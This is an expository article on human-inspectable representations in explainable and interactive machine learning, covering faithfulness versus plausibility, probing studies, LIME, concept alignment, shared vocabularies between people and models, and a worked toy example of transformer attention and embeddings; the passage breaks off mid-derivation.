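# Human-inspectable representations in interactive and explainable machine learning

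## What a representation is, and what it takes to inspect one

In machine learning, a representation is the list of values that a model computes from an input and uses to make its prediction. A spam filter may turn an email into word counts, while a language model turns the same email into thousands of learned numbers. A representation is human-inspectable if a person can state what each part means and check that meaning against the input.

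Such representations matter to two fields. Explainable machine learning serves people who must act on a prediction, such as doctors or loan officers, and want to know what it is based on. Interactive machine learning serves people who want to shape or repair a model themselves. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) write in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that researchers mostly pursued the two separately, with explainable systems giving users no control and interactive systems giving them some control but seldom an explanation.

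### One sentence in three forms

Take a one-line restaurant review: "The waiter was cold but the soup was hot." Most people find a complaint about the service in it and none about the food. A model could receive the sentence in any of these forms (the numbers in the middle row are invented):

| Form | What the sentence becomes |
|---|---|
| Word counts | the 2, was 2, waiter 1, cold 1, but 1, soup 1, hot 1, every other word 0 |
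| Contextual embedding | 0.41, −1.27, 0.08, and so on for thousands of numbers |
| Answers to yes/no questions | Was a member of staff unfriendly? Yes. Was the food cold? No. Does the review mention a price? No. |

Each position in such a list is a dimension. In the word counts, each dimension stands for one word, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of them zero for any one review. The counts show exactly which words the review contains, but not what was cold, because "The waiter was hot but the soup was cold" has the same counts when "waiter" and "soup" are swapped.

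An embedding is a vector of learned numbers used as a representation. BERT and later language models compute contextual embeddings, in which each word's vector depends on the words around it, because the network mixes information between positions at every layer. "Cold" therefore gets different numbers beside "waiter" than beside "soup", so the model can use a distinction that word counts lose. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small language model that *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested on medical cases, has 3,584 numbers per position at each layer. A reader can compare whole vectors to learn that two reviews resemble each other, but can learn almost nothing from a single number. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the usual reason, which is that one dimension may carry several unrelated properties at once.

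A reader can check each yes/no answer against the review, but the answers reveal nothing that the questions don't cover, such as whether the waiter spoiled the evening. Each question names a concept, meaning a property with a name people understand, such as "unfriendly staff" in a review or "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird. *Position* (2025) states the ideal: a dimension is interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

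### Readable, and true of the model

That ideal covers the link between a dimension and the input, but not the link between the dimension and the prediction. The best-known definition of interpretability also leaves out the second link. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". But an explanation can be understandable and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction.

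A human-inspectable representation must be readable, so that a person can state what a part means, and faithful, so that the model's prediction depends on that part with that meaning. Suppose a model predicts star ratings from the yes/no answers, and someone changes the answer to "Was a member of staff unfriendly?" from yes to no. If the predicted rating never changes, on this review or any other, the entry is readable but not faithful, because the prediction doesn't depend on it.

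A person can read information off a model's representation even when the task gave the model no reason to use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this with models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in this data, tracking it could not help a model do the task. They then froze the trained models and trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to identify the tense of new sentences from the models' sentence vectors. The probes were right 78 to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained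 word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, the probes were right only 60 to 63 percent of the time.

Those models were small and predate the current generation, but the pattern persists. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examined language models acting as agents and found that a linear probe could recover the value of the available actions from the models' hidden states, even when the model went on to choose the worse action. The study by Basu and colleagues has higher stakes, but its evidence is less clear. Physicians had judged 144 of 400 patient cases hazardous, and Qwen's written answers flagged 65 of those 144, or 45%. A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The paper subtracts the detection rate from the probe's score and reports a gap of 53 points.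 This is hard to defend, because the detection rate depends on how readily the model flags a case and the probe's score does not. The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the source would score about 0.83, so some of the probe's success may come from detecting the source rather than the hazard.

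It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude too quickly that a dimension does nothing. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a language model on some 86 million Amazon reviews and found one unit, the "sentiment neuron", whose value predicted whether a review was positive. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025), work that first appeared in 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted this neuron and trained a new classifier. Accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences went from 91.76 percent to 91.87. Because the new classifier could draw on the same information elsewhere in the vector, the result shows that the neuron was replaceable, not that it did nothing. To learn whether a finished model depends on a dimension, one has to change that dimension's value and leave the rest of the model alone. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* took this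 approach with later models. It identified a direction (a weighted combination of dimensions) running from negative to positive sentiment and showed that intervening on it influenced the output, on both toy tasks and real film reviews.

The words "in that sense" in the second requirement also matter, because a representation may influence the output without doing what its label suggests. This can happen with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a dense vector as a few active entries out of many. Researchers label each entry, or feature, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, 2026) removed single features in many contexts and found that few had one consistent effect. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared descriptions of what activates a feature with descriptions of what the feature does to the output. Among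 features for which both descriptions were reliable, the two differed in 70.7 percent of cases.

Looking at an explanation cannot settle whether it is faithful. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge, Jacovi and Goldberg point out, would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace these to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
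- A model that decides alike on similar inputs reasons alike about them.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Erasure tests delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. They rely on the independence assumption, which is doubtful even in the restaurant review, because what "cold" contributes depends on "waiter". Since none of the assumptions is likely to hold in full, Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than judging it faithful or unfaithful. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem and says that verdicts can vary across tasks and models.

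### The interactive learning loop

Faithfulness matters even more when people correct the explanations they see. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) divides this correction process into two steps. In the debugging session, the model makes predictions for a selection of items and displays a reason for each, such as the image region that drove the prediction, and a person marks the reasons that are wrong. In the update step, an algorithm changes the model to fit those corrections, and the next session starts from the changed model.

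EluciDebug, a prototype that Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built for sorting emails into folders, runs the whole loop on word counts. Its classifier, a multinomial naive Bayes model, gives each folder a score:

score(folder) = Pr(folder) × the product, over all words in the email, of Pr(word | folder)^(count of the word)

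Pr(folder) is the folder's share of all training emails, and Pr(word | folder) is an estimate of how common the word is in that folder. The classifier picks the folder with the highest score. The screen sizes each word in the email by how strongly it indicates one folder over the other, so a user can see that "stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup) makes the hockey folder more likely. Users can then raise or lower the importance of a word or add one that is missing. In an evaluation using emails on everyday topics and a classifier simple enough to display in full, participants understood the system 52 percent better than those who used a conventional learning system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

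The effect of a correction depends on the form of the representation. Suppose a model wrongly classifies the restaurant review as a complaint about food. With word counts, the user can see that "cold" is responsible and lower its weight, but this also makes the model more likely to miss "The soup was cold". With yes/no answers, the user can change a wrong "yes" under "Was the food cold?", which corrects this prediction but not necessarily the next. A contextual embedding has no single entry that the user can interpret and edit. The user can supply the right label, or perhaps mark a word as irrelevant, and rely on retraining to find the right adjustment among thousands of numbers.

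### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

EluciDebug's explanation consists of the same terms as the model's formula. Shallow decision trees and linear models with few inputs are also readable by design, but they work poorly on images and other raw data in which no single input value means much by itself.

For deep networks, researchers more often use a separate method to produce the explanation afterwards. LIME, for example, generates random variations of an input, records the network's prediction for each, fits a simple model to those predictions and presents that model's weights as the explanation. This leaves the network unchanged, so it loses no accuracy. But the random sampling can make the explanation imprecise. Teso and colleagues point out that in an interactive setting, a flaw the user sees may exist only in the explanation, so correcting it wastes the user's effort and teaches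 the model nothing. Highlighting is also ambiguous. If a method highlights a red sports car, the prediction might depend on the object being a car, a sports car, or red. Highlighting "cold" in the review likewise doesn't show whether the model treated it as a remark on temperature or on manners.

Concept-based models are only partly open to inspection. One part, usually an opaque network, computes concept values from the raw input, and a simpler part predicts from those values alone. A person can follow the step from concepts to prediction but not the step from input to concepts.

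Cynthia Rudin argues that models readable by design give more faithful explanations than those added later. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified like any other. Their example is attention, the weights a network gives to different words of its input. Several researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. It is easy to accept that a small decision tree is inherently interpretable, because the tree is the entire computation. This is much less obvious when a learned network supplies the values that the readable part uses.

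### Three levels of evaluation

The readability of a representation is an empirical question, and Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests by how closely they resemble actual use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users on the real task. For example, researchers might compare the diagnoses doctors make with and without the system's explanations. This tests the system in its intended use, but it is slow and expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but it simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. In the word intrusion test, participants see the top words of a dimension mixed with one word that doesn't belong, and try to pick it out. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead scores a formal stand-in for readability, such as how few entries of a representation are active at once. It costs the least, but it depends on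 prior evidence from human subjects that the stand-in tracks what people understand. When Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed this scheme, it was an open question which stand-ins predict success on which real tasks.

Even when an explanation helps real users with a real task, it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the system reached its answer. Forward simulation, a human-grounded task, comes closer to testing faithfulness. Participants get an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

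## The case for a vocabulary that people and learning systems share

Explanations carry information from a model to a person, and corrections and advice carry information back. An explanation is only as clear as its terms, and people can state much of what they know about a task only in their own terms. They are unlikely to learn a neural network's internal code, and exchanging raw examples takes too much effort. A system that explains itself and takes advice therefore needs named concepts, and each name must refer to the same thing in the model as it does for the person.

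Each of these steps has weak points. The conclusion is also narrower than it may seem, because it concerns only the terms that people and the system use to communicate and does not specify how the system computes its answers.

### An explanation is only as clear as its terms

A linear regression is one of the easiest models to explain because it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes one that still confused its users, social workers who decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse. The model uses over 400 input features, based on data such as demographics, criminal history and earlier referrals, to give them a risk score from 1 to 20. In user studies, the researchers also showed the social workers how much each feature contributed to the score. Most of the confusion and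 distrust came from the features themselves rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

People had selected these input features by hand and described them in ordinary English, which made them interpretable by the usual standard. But one had the confusing description "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those about food aid, were clear but seemed unrelated to risk. One expert saw that missing birth dates for two parents significantly lowered the predicted risk, and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

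Zytek and colleagues therefore replace the single word "interpretable" with several properties. An input feature is readable if users know the words and codes in it, and understandable if it refers to something in the world that they can reason about. The logarithm of humidity may be readable without being understandable. A feature is meaningful if users have reason to believe that it is related to the outcome, and the missing birth dates are not meaningful in this sense. A feature is simulatable if users could recompute it from the raw data. "Test grade over time", from an online course, is not simulatable because it could be a trend or the difference between the latest grade and the average.

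Rewording can fix some of these faults without losing information. For example, "gender is male: TRUE" can become "Gender: male". Other repairs do lose some. The researchers suggest adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one count, because screeners had too much data to take in. But if the regression weights the three kinds differently, two families with the same total can get different scores, and the shorter explanation cannot show why.

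These lessons come from five applied projects, and the paper reports no controlled comparison of clearer and less clear input features. Such evidence is rare. The researchers found 106 papers that discuss interpretable features, but only 30 offered a definition or measure, and only one measured interpretability directly in a user study. Still, the child-welfare case shows that a simple formula does not make up for confusing features.

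A single pixel means nothing to a person, so LIME cuts an image into patches and uses those as its terms. It then creates variations of the image by hiding some of the patches, and describes each variation as a list with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one. Most image networks cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so LIME fills each hidden patch with that patch's average colour.

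In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) show how much an explanation can depend on the colour used to hide parts of an image. A network classified a photograph as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83 percent. When they filled every patch but one with its own average colour, the probability was still 77 percent, because the filled patches kept enough of the dog's colours and edges. When they filled the same patches with black, it fell to 9 percent. An explainer that uses average colours therefore has only 6 percentage points to distribute among the hidden patches, compared with 74 for one that uses black. Black can also distort the explanation, since a network may associate it with a particular class.

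Numerical data have a similar problem. Suppose LIME explains a prediction for an item with a value of 6.5, and the bins are below 5, from 5 to 7, and 7 or above. It records a 1 for values in the same bin as 6.5 and a 0 for all others, so 2 and 9 become indistinguishable. In this invented example, the network gives a class a probability of 0.1 below 5 and 0.9 everywhere else. When a linear model is fitted to the ones and zeros, the bin's importance is the average prediction inside the bin minus the average outside it. If 90 percent of the outside samples lie below 5, the importance is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. If only 10 percent do, it is 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08, although the network is the same. Sokol and Flach show mathematically that the importance depends on the sampling. They recommend decision trees instead, which can place the boundaries where the network's predictions change.

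In their view, the representation determines which question an explanation answers, and misusing it "can make or break an explainer". In the dog example, "What if these patches were blurred?" and "What if these patches were black?" have different answers, and a user who sees only the highlighted patches does not know which question LIME's explanation answers.

### Advice, and two ways to do without shared terms

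Users could correct EluciDebug, the email sorter described earlier, because they and its classifier both worked with words. Most modern systems share no such vocabulary with their users. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, a position paper for the AAAI conference of 2022, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that these systems need an interface made of symbols that people already understand. They reject two alternatives.

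People could learn the system's internal representation. The paper briefly dismisses this as a poor way for people to design their own future. A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to do it, because a single dimension may encode several unrelated properties.

The other alternative is to exchange raw data, such as images, videos or recorded movements. Researchers already do this when they train a system by asking people which of two clips of its behaviour they prefer. Kambhampati and colleagues object that this method demands too much mental effort when a task involves knowledge that people can put into words. For example, a person could tell a household robot in one sentence to stay out of the kitchen while anyone is cooking. Teaching the same rule with clips would require the person to judge many pairs, and the two clips in each pair might also differ in the robot's speed or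 route, which would leave the reason for the preference unclear.

The argument from mental effort is plausible, but the paper does not measure that effort. The argument is also weaker for skills that are easier to show than describe, such as a tennis serve. The paper allows for this by proposing symbols to supplement images and demonstrations rather than replace them.

EXPAND, one of the group's systems, combines the two. It trains an agent by trial and error on the pixels of a game, with help from a person. In earlier methods, the person marked the relevant regions of the screen. In EXPAND, the person names the relevant objects, and an existing object detector finds the regions. The agent still learns from pixels and builds its own internal representation, but the person only has to name objects.

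*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) names "interfacing" as one of four principles for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Under this principle, users should be able to guide the system and understand its explanations through shared representations. These can range from learned vectors through graphs and annotated code to formal logic. Logic has the clearest meaning, but people often have to write it by hand. A shared vocabulary could therefore be a list of plain yes/no questions rather than a formal language.

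### Can the interface be faithful if the inside is unreadable?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that works with people needs symbols in its interface with them, and that those symbols must already have a meaning for the people involved. Abstractions that a machine develops for its own efficiency don't qualify, because there is little reason to expect them to match human ones. Whether the system must also reason in symbols is, they say, an open question, and their argument holds either way.

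Another of the group's projects uses such an interface to produce explanations. A user asks why the system chose its plan over the one the user expected. The system runs many samples through its internal model or simulator, and classifiers, one for each of the user's concepts, label the resulting states. The system uses these labels to learn a small symbolic model, mainly of when each action is possible and what it costs. It can then answer that the user's plan fails at a certain step because a certain condition does not hold, and it attaches a confidence based on the accuracy of the classifiers and the number of samples.

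Whether such an explanation can be faithful depends partly on its content. Anyone with access to the simulator can test the explanation "This action fails when the door is locked" by locking and unlocking the door. The explanation can be true of the system's internal model even though that model has no entry for "locked". But it does not describe how the system searched for its plan, or why the system considered some options and ignored others.

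Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that symbols need not mirror the internal computation. His example is a crossing used only by self-driving cars. The cars could coordinate without traffic lights, but pedestrians, engineers and regulators would still need a simple signal to understand and control the traffic. He similarly expects symbols to matter less for computation and more as an interface for specifying, checking and regulating what AI systems do.

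This works well for requirements. A rule that cars must stop for pedestrians does not describe how a car computes its path, so it cannot be an unfaithful description, and an inspector can check the car's behaviour against it. It works less well for explanations. Sun writes that explainable AI aims to construct explanations that are meaningful to users, not necessarily to expose every internal computation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In Sun's account of symbols, once one symbol covers two different situations, no later reasoning can recover the difference. The same would hold if an interface reported two different internal states with the same word.

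Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, consider the case where the mapping from the internal representation to the displayed concepts is invertible, so that each can be computed exactly from the other. Any relation between the internal representation and the prediction can then be restated in terms of the concepts without loss, though the restatement may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

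Short lists of concepts do not meet this condition. Twenty yes/no concepts allow 1,048,576 combinations of answers, far too few to capture every state of a vector with thousands of continuous values. Even where an invertible mapping exists, Marconato and colleagues estimate that learning it could take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples for ℓ yes/no concepts if the internal representation scrambles them, or about a million for twenty concepts. If each concept already has its own internal entry, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ. The large figure is a worst case, and a less scrambled representation would need fewer examples. But even someone who only wants a good interface has a reason to care about a model's internal representation, which supports Cynthia Rudin's preference for models that are readable by design.

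An interface on top of an unreadable system can therefore make particular claims that are faithful to the system, and people can test these claims by changing something and watching the result. But nobody has a general method to show that the interface reports everything a prediction depends on.

### Collecting concepts, grounding them and noticing gaps

Anyone who builds such an interface has to choose its concepts, connect them to data, and deal with missing concepts. Kambhampati and colleagues treat each of these tasks as an open research problem.

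The concepts can come from users, developers or documents about the field. For everyday scenes, existing software can list the objects in an image and the relations between them. Specialised fields need their own lists of concepts, and the paper suggests shared databases so that many systems and users can divide the work of building them. Methods that let a system discover its own concepts avoid this work, but people may not understand those concepts.

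Grounding a concept means connecting its name to the data, usually by training a classifier on examples with and without the concept. The classifier should apply the word approximately as the end user would. Labels from crowd workers are good enough for "chair" or "red", on which most people agree. They are less suitable for terms that only specialists use, which may require examples from those specialists. Every classifier makes mistakes, so any system that uses its output has to allow for false positives.

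The hardest problem may be that the vocabulary is almost always incomplete. When the planning system described above searches for an explanation and finds none, it can conclude that a concept may be missing. The danger is greater when the system interprets a person's behaviour, because it may find a wrong explanation that fits. Suppose a person repeatedly steers a robot around a dog sleeping on a carpet. If the robot's vocabulary contains "carpet" but not "sleeping dog", it may learn to avoid carpets, and it cannot detect the error from its data until the dog moves. As a safeguard, the paper suggests that the system always keep some uncertainty about what it infers from people. When the system suspects a gap, it can highlight the relevant part of the image and ask the person for a word.

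### When a name means the same thing on both sides

A classifier can match its training labels well and still respond to something other than what the user has in mind. Marconato and colleagues set out to define when a model's concept matches the user's. They start from the ambiguity of the highlighted red sports car. Naming the concept removes that ambiguity only if the model's entry represents what the reader understands by the name. They therefore treat interpretability as communication between a machine and a particular person, and define the learning problem as finding a representation that makes this communication possible.

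In their framework, a machine and a person receive the same input. The machine turns it into a list of entries, and the person perceives it through their own concepts. Neither the entries nor the concepts have to match the causes that produced the input. A ripe apple looks the way it does because of biological processes that most people know nothing about. "Redness" is not one of those causes, but it is still a usable concept.

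The name transfer game tests whether a person's names fit the machine's entries. The person has a set of knobs, each controlling one property of an object, such as its colour or size, and a screen that shows the machine's entries. If turning the size knob changes one entry in a way the person can follow, the person can give that entry the name "size".

Being able to change one property of an input at a time helps show which property an entry responds to. If every sports car in a collection of photographs is red, an entry that responds to redness and one that responds to sports cars will look identical. A picture of a blue sports car tells them apart. In practice, people collect or construct labelled inputs and look for entries that match the labels. This approximates direct control over the properties only to the extent that the inputs vary one property at a time.

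Concept alignment is the condition under which the game succeeds. In its simplest form, for properties that can change independently, it requires that every machine entry j meant for people can be written as

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here G_π(j) is the one human-understandable property matched to entry j, N_j is independent random noise, and μ_j is the function that turns the property into the entry's value. Every such property must have at least one entry. The formula comes with two conditions:

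- As long as the matched property stays fixed, the entry does not change when anything else about the input changes.
- As the matched property increases, the average value of the entry always rises or always falls.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which many researchers had linked to interpretability. A disentangled entry contains information about at most one property. Marconato and colleagues added the second because an entry can depend on a single property and still be unreadable, as these invented values show:

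| Entry | Small, medium, large red object | Small, medium, large blue object | Disentangled? | Aligned with size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 9 | 1, 4, 9 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4, 9, 1 | 4, 9, 1 | Yes | No |
| C | 1, 4, 9 | 3, 6, 11 | No | No |

Entry B depends on size alone, but its value rises and then falls as size increases, so a person could not guess the value for an object slightly larger than medium. If there were many possible sizes and their values were in random order, the entry would be useless to a reader, even though a computer could decode it perfectly. Entry C mixes in colour, so a reader who sees its value rise cannot tell whether the object became larger or turned blue. Aligned entries also cannot have leakage, which is information that a concept's name does not cover.

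Real concepts often depend on each other. Heating metal changes its colour, so a person would expect the machine's entries for temperature and colour to change together in the same way. Some concepts also need several numbers. A machine may store a position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of left–right and up–down. The framework covers such cases by comparing groups of entries with groups of concepts and requiring that the person can anticipate how a change in one group affects the other. The mathematics cannot determine which changes a person can anticipate, so the paper leaves that to user studies.

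An explanation can fail even with alignment, because a reader may be distracted or overloaded, or may misread a bad layout. Alignment also doesn't have to be perfect, since people understand each other without agreeing on the exact meaning of every word. A model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a reliable "red", but it hardly matters how the colour entry in its representation responds to blue.

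Alignment and faithfulness are also independent. An entry can match a diner's judgement on every review without affecting the predicted star rating, and an entry that affects the rating can have a misleading name.

### Different people use different concepts

If alignment is always with a particular person, one vocabulary may not serve everyone. An explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which may mean nothing to the patient. Needs also differ between professions in ways developers may not foresee. Zytek and colleagues worked with security analysts whose model summarised network activity in input features such as the number of failed requests. The analysts preferred the original log entries because they had to investigate the specific addresses a machine had contacted.

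For everyday words, the differences may be small enough to ignore. For other words, Marconato and colleagues suggest training the concepts on general labels first and then adjusting them with a few labels from the user. The system could also ask only about the concepts on which it and the user agree least. To find them, it would have to estimate alignment before it has the user's labels, and Marconato and colleagues leave open how to do this. Most existing methods take their labels from general sources. Lage and Doshi-Velez are among the few to have learned concepts interactively with the person who will use them.

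The case for shared terms still holds despite this objection, but providing them takes more work. A hospital might need one set of concepts for its doctors and another for its patients, and would have to check that each set matches its readers' understanding and is faithful to the same model.

### Machines may have concepts that people lack

A more serious objection is that human vocabulary may be too small. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Their example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and the general idea behind it, if there was one, still has no name. An explanation limited to existing Go terms would have to omit or mislabel that idea.

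They propose inventing new words, so that people and models can share a vocabulary without people having to know its terms already. As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model by learning an embedding for each and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another controlled their variety. A third stood for what makes an answer good by the model's own standard, so that people could study that standard. They would also rename the "sentiment neuron", because the familiar label can lead people to assume that the neuron tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment.

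The best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters. All four had won world championship titles, so the demonstration used the best students available. Hewitt and colleagues say that a new concept must be within reach of what the learner already knows. Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated the need for such teaching and suggested borrowing methods from tutoring software. Neither proposal would much help a patient or a loan applicant who has one decision to understand and no time for lessons.

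One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but point out that conversation would be clumsy if people had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts on their own. Hewitt and colleagues think the gap is more likely to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. Both predictions are extrapolations, and the answer may differ between ordinary language, where models learn from human text, and games like Go, where a program can learn from its own play.

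### Doesn't fluent language already solve the problem?

The newest objection to readable internal representations is that they are no longer needed, because people and machines now share a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) explains that mastery of language was a longstanding goal of AI research because a system that understood language "could be controlled by being spoken to". Anyone can now tell a language model what to do and ask it for its reasons.

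But using the same words does not guarantee the same meanings. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) points out that human conversation evolved between people with shared perceptual and social experience, whereas training data, design choices and companies' aims shape a language model's output. Chat interfaces hide this difference by copying the layout of messaging apps and showing blinking dots that make a computation look like a person pausing to think.

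*What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) examined how people and conversational agents negotiate the meaning of words such as "good" and "memorable". Sixteen people planned activities with a language model that was instructed to question their definitions and build on them. Of the eleven who answered the final survey, seven felt it had followed their personal meaning and four felt it had not. The sample is too small to estimate a general rate, but people can feel misunderstood even after a fluent conversation.

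In the team's other study, twenty people talked to an agent whose lines the researchers had written in advance. A majority still described it in terms such as "thought partner", "collaborator" or "helpful assistant". A script has no representation of what a "good activity" is for a particular person, so the impression of a shared understanding came from the wording and from the participants. Of 15 people who had accepted "thrilling" as the meaning of a good activity, 12 later switched to a baking class after learning that the friend they were planning for loved baking. They may have changed their minds about the friend rather than about the word "good".

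A model's account of its own reasons has the same weakness, since greater fluency makes it more convincing without making it more faithful.

Fluent language makes some parts of the problem easier. A user can give advice in a sentence, and a language model can propose concepts or label thousands of examples at little cost. Marconato and colleagues warn that concepts collected this way may be incomplete or mix several meanings, and are not guaranteed to align with those of a specific person. A restaurant owner who asks a language model to count complaints about "cold staff" may get a total that includes complaints about shy waiters and unheated dining rooms. If the system records a yes or no for each review, the owner can find those cases and correct them.

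## Why contextual embeddings are hard to read

Individual numbers in a contextual embedding mean little on their own because of how the model computes them and what its training rewards.

### How the vector for "cold" comes to depend on "waiter"

BERT and most later language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. A transformer starts by looking up a stored vector for each word and combining it with information about the word's position. Each layer then updates every word's vector with information from the other words, in a step called attention.

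A toy version with three invented numbers per word shows how this works. The first number stands for food and the second for staff. The third is 1 in the first half of the review and −1 in the second half. In "The waiter was cold but the soup was hot", three of the words start out like this:

- waiter: (0, 2, 1)
- cold: (1, 1, 1)
- soup: (2, 0, −1)

At this point "cold" leans neither towards food nor towards staff. Attention changes that in three steps:

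1. The layer scores each word's relevance to "cold" with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. "Waiter" scores 1×0 + 1×2 + 1×1 = 3. "Cold" itself also scores 3, and "soup" scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1.
2. It turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. "Waiter" and "cold" each get a weight of 0.47, and "soup" gets 0.06.
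3. It adds up the three vectors in these proportions. The new vector for "cold" is about (0.60, 1.40, 0.87), which leans towards staff.

Swapping "soup" and "waiter" gives "The soup was cold but the waiter was hot". The same steps now produce about (1.40, 0.60, 0.87), which leans towards food.

A real layer first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, so training determines which words count as relevant to each other. It also adds the result to the word's previous vector and passes the sum through a small network. The next layer repeats this with the updated vectors. After several layers, the vector for "cold" can contain information from a third word that reached it through the vector for "waiter".

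Search and classification usually need one vector for the whole text, and many models get it by combining the word vectors, which is called pooling. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model for text, images and sound. The model runs the input through 24 layers, averages the resulting word vectors, multiplies the average by a learned matrix to get 768 numbers, and scales the result to length 1. In the toy example, averaging the three updated vectors gives (0.90, 1.10, 0.30) for the original review and (1.10, 0.90, 0.30) for the swapped one. Averaging the starting vectors would give (1, 1, 0.33) for both.

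### What context adds, and how well the vectors work

Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give every occurrence of "cold" the same vector. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how well one fixed vector per word could replace the contextual vectors from three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. On average, the best fixed vector explained less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's contextual vectors.

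The vectors for "the", "of" and "to" were among the most variable across contexts, although such words hardly have several meanings. The models therefore do not simply use one fixed vector for each dictionary sense of a word, and a reader could not decode the vector for "cold" by matching it to "unfriendly" or "low in temperature".

Current benchmarks show how useful these vectors are, but not how much context contributes, because they include no static embeddings for comparison. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung et al., 2025) compared 13 embedding models with people on 16 tasks that involved classifying texts, grouping them, ranking them by relevance or rating their similarity. Across 26 combinations of task and language, people averaged 77.6 out of 100 and came fourth, while the best model averaged 80.1. The gaps were much larger in single categories. In English classification, the best model scored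 87.1 and people 70.3, but on the sentiment of Arabic texts, people scored 95.0 and the best model 77.5.

The human scores are rough estimates. All annotators were men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology, no task had more than 50 items, and only one person annotated each task outside English. Some tasks also lack a clear right answer. For example, two annotators who grouped scientific papers by topic agreed no more than chance would predict. A model that outscores people on such a task may only have learned the habits of whoever assigned the original labels.

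Embeddings are also cheap, so a readable replacement has to compete on both accuracy and price. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compares 26 embedding models with ten language models given the same 37 tasks as written prompts. The best embedding model scored 77.2 and the best language model 77.6, a difference within statistical noise, but one run cost $0.11 with the embedding model and $154 with the language model. The language model was better at finding relevant documents (64.5 to 56.0). Embeddings were better at classification (90.8 to 85.2), although they had the advantage of labelled examples that the prompts did not include.

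### Nothing in the task fixes the axes

People usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose someone multiplies every vector by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or mirrors the whole space without stretching it. Such a matrix satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, so for any two vectors u and v:

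(Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v

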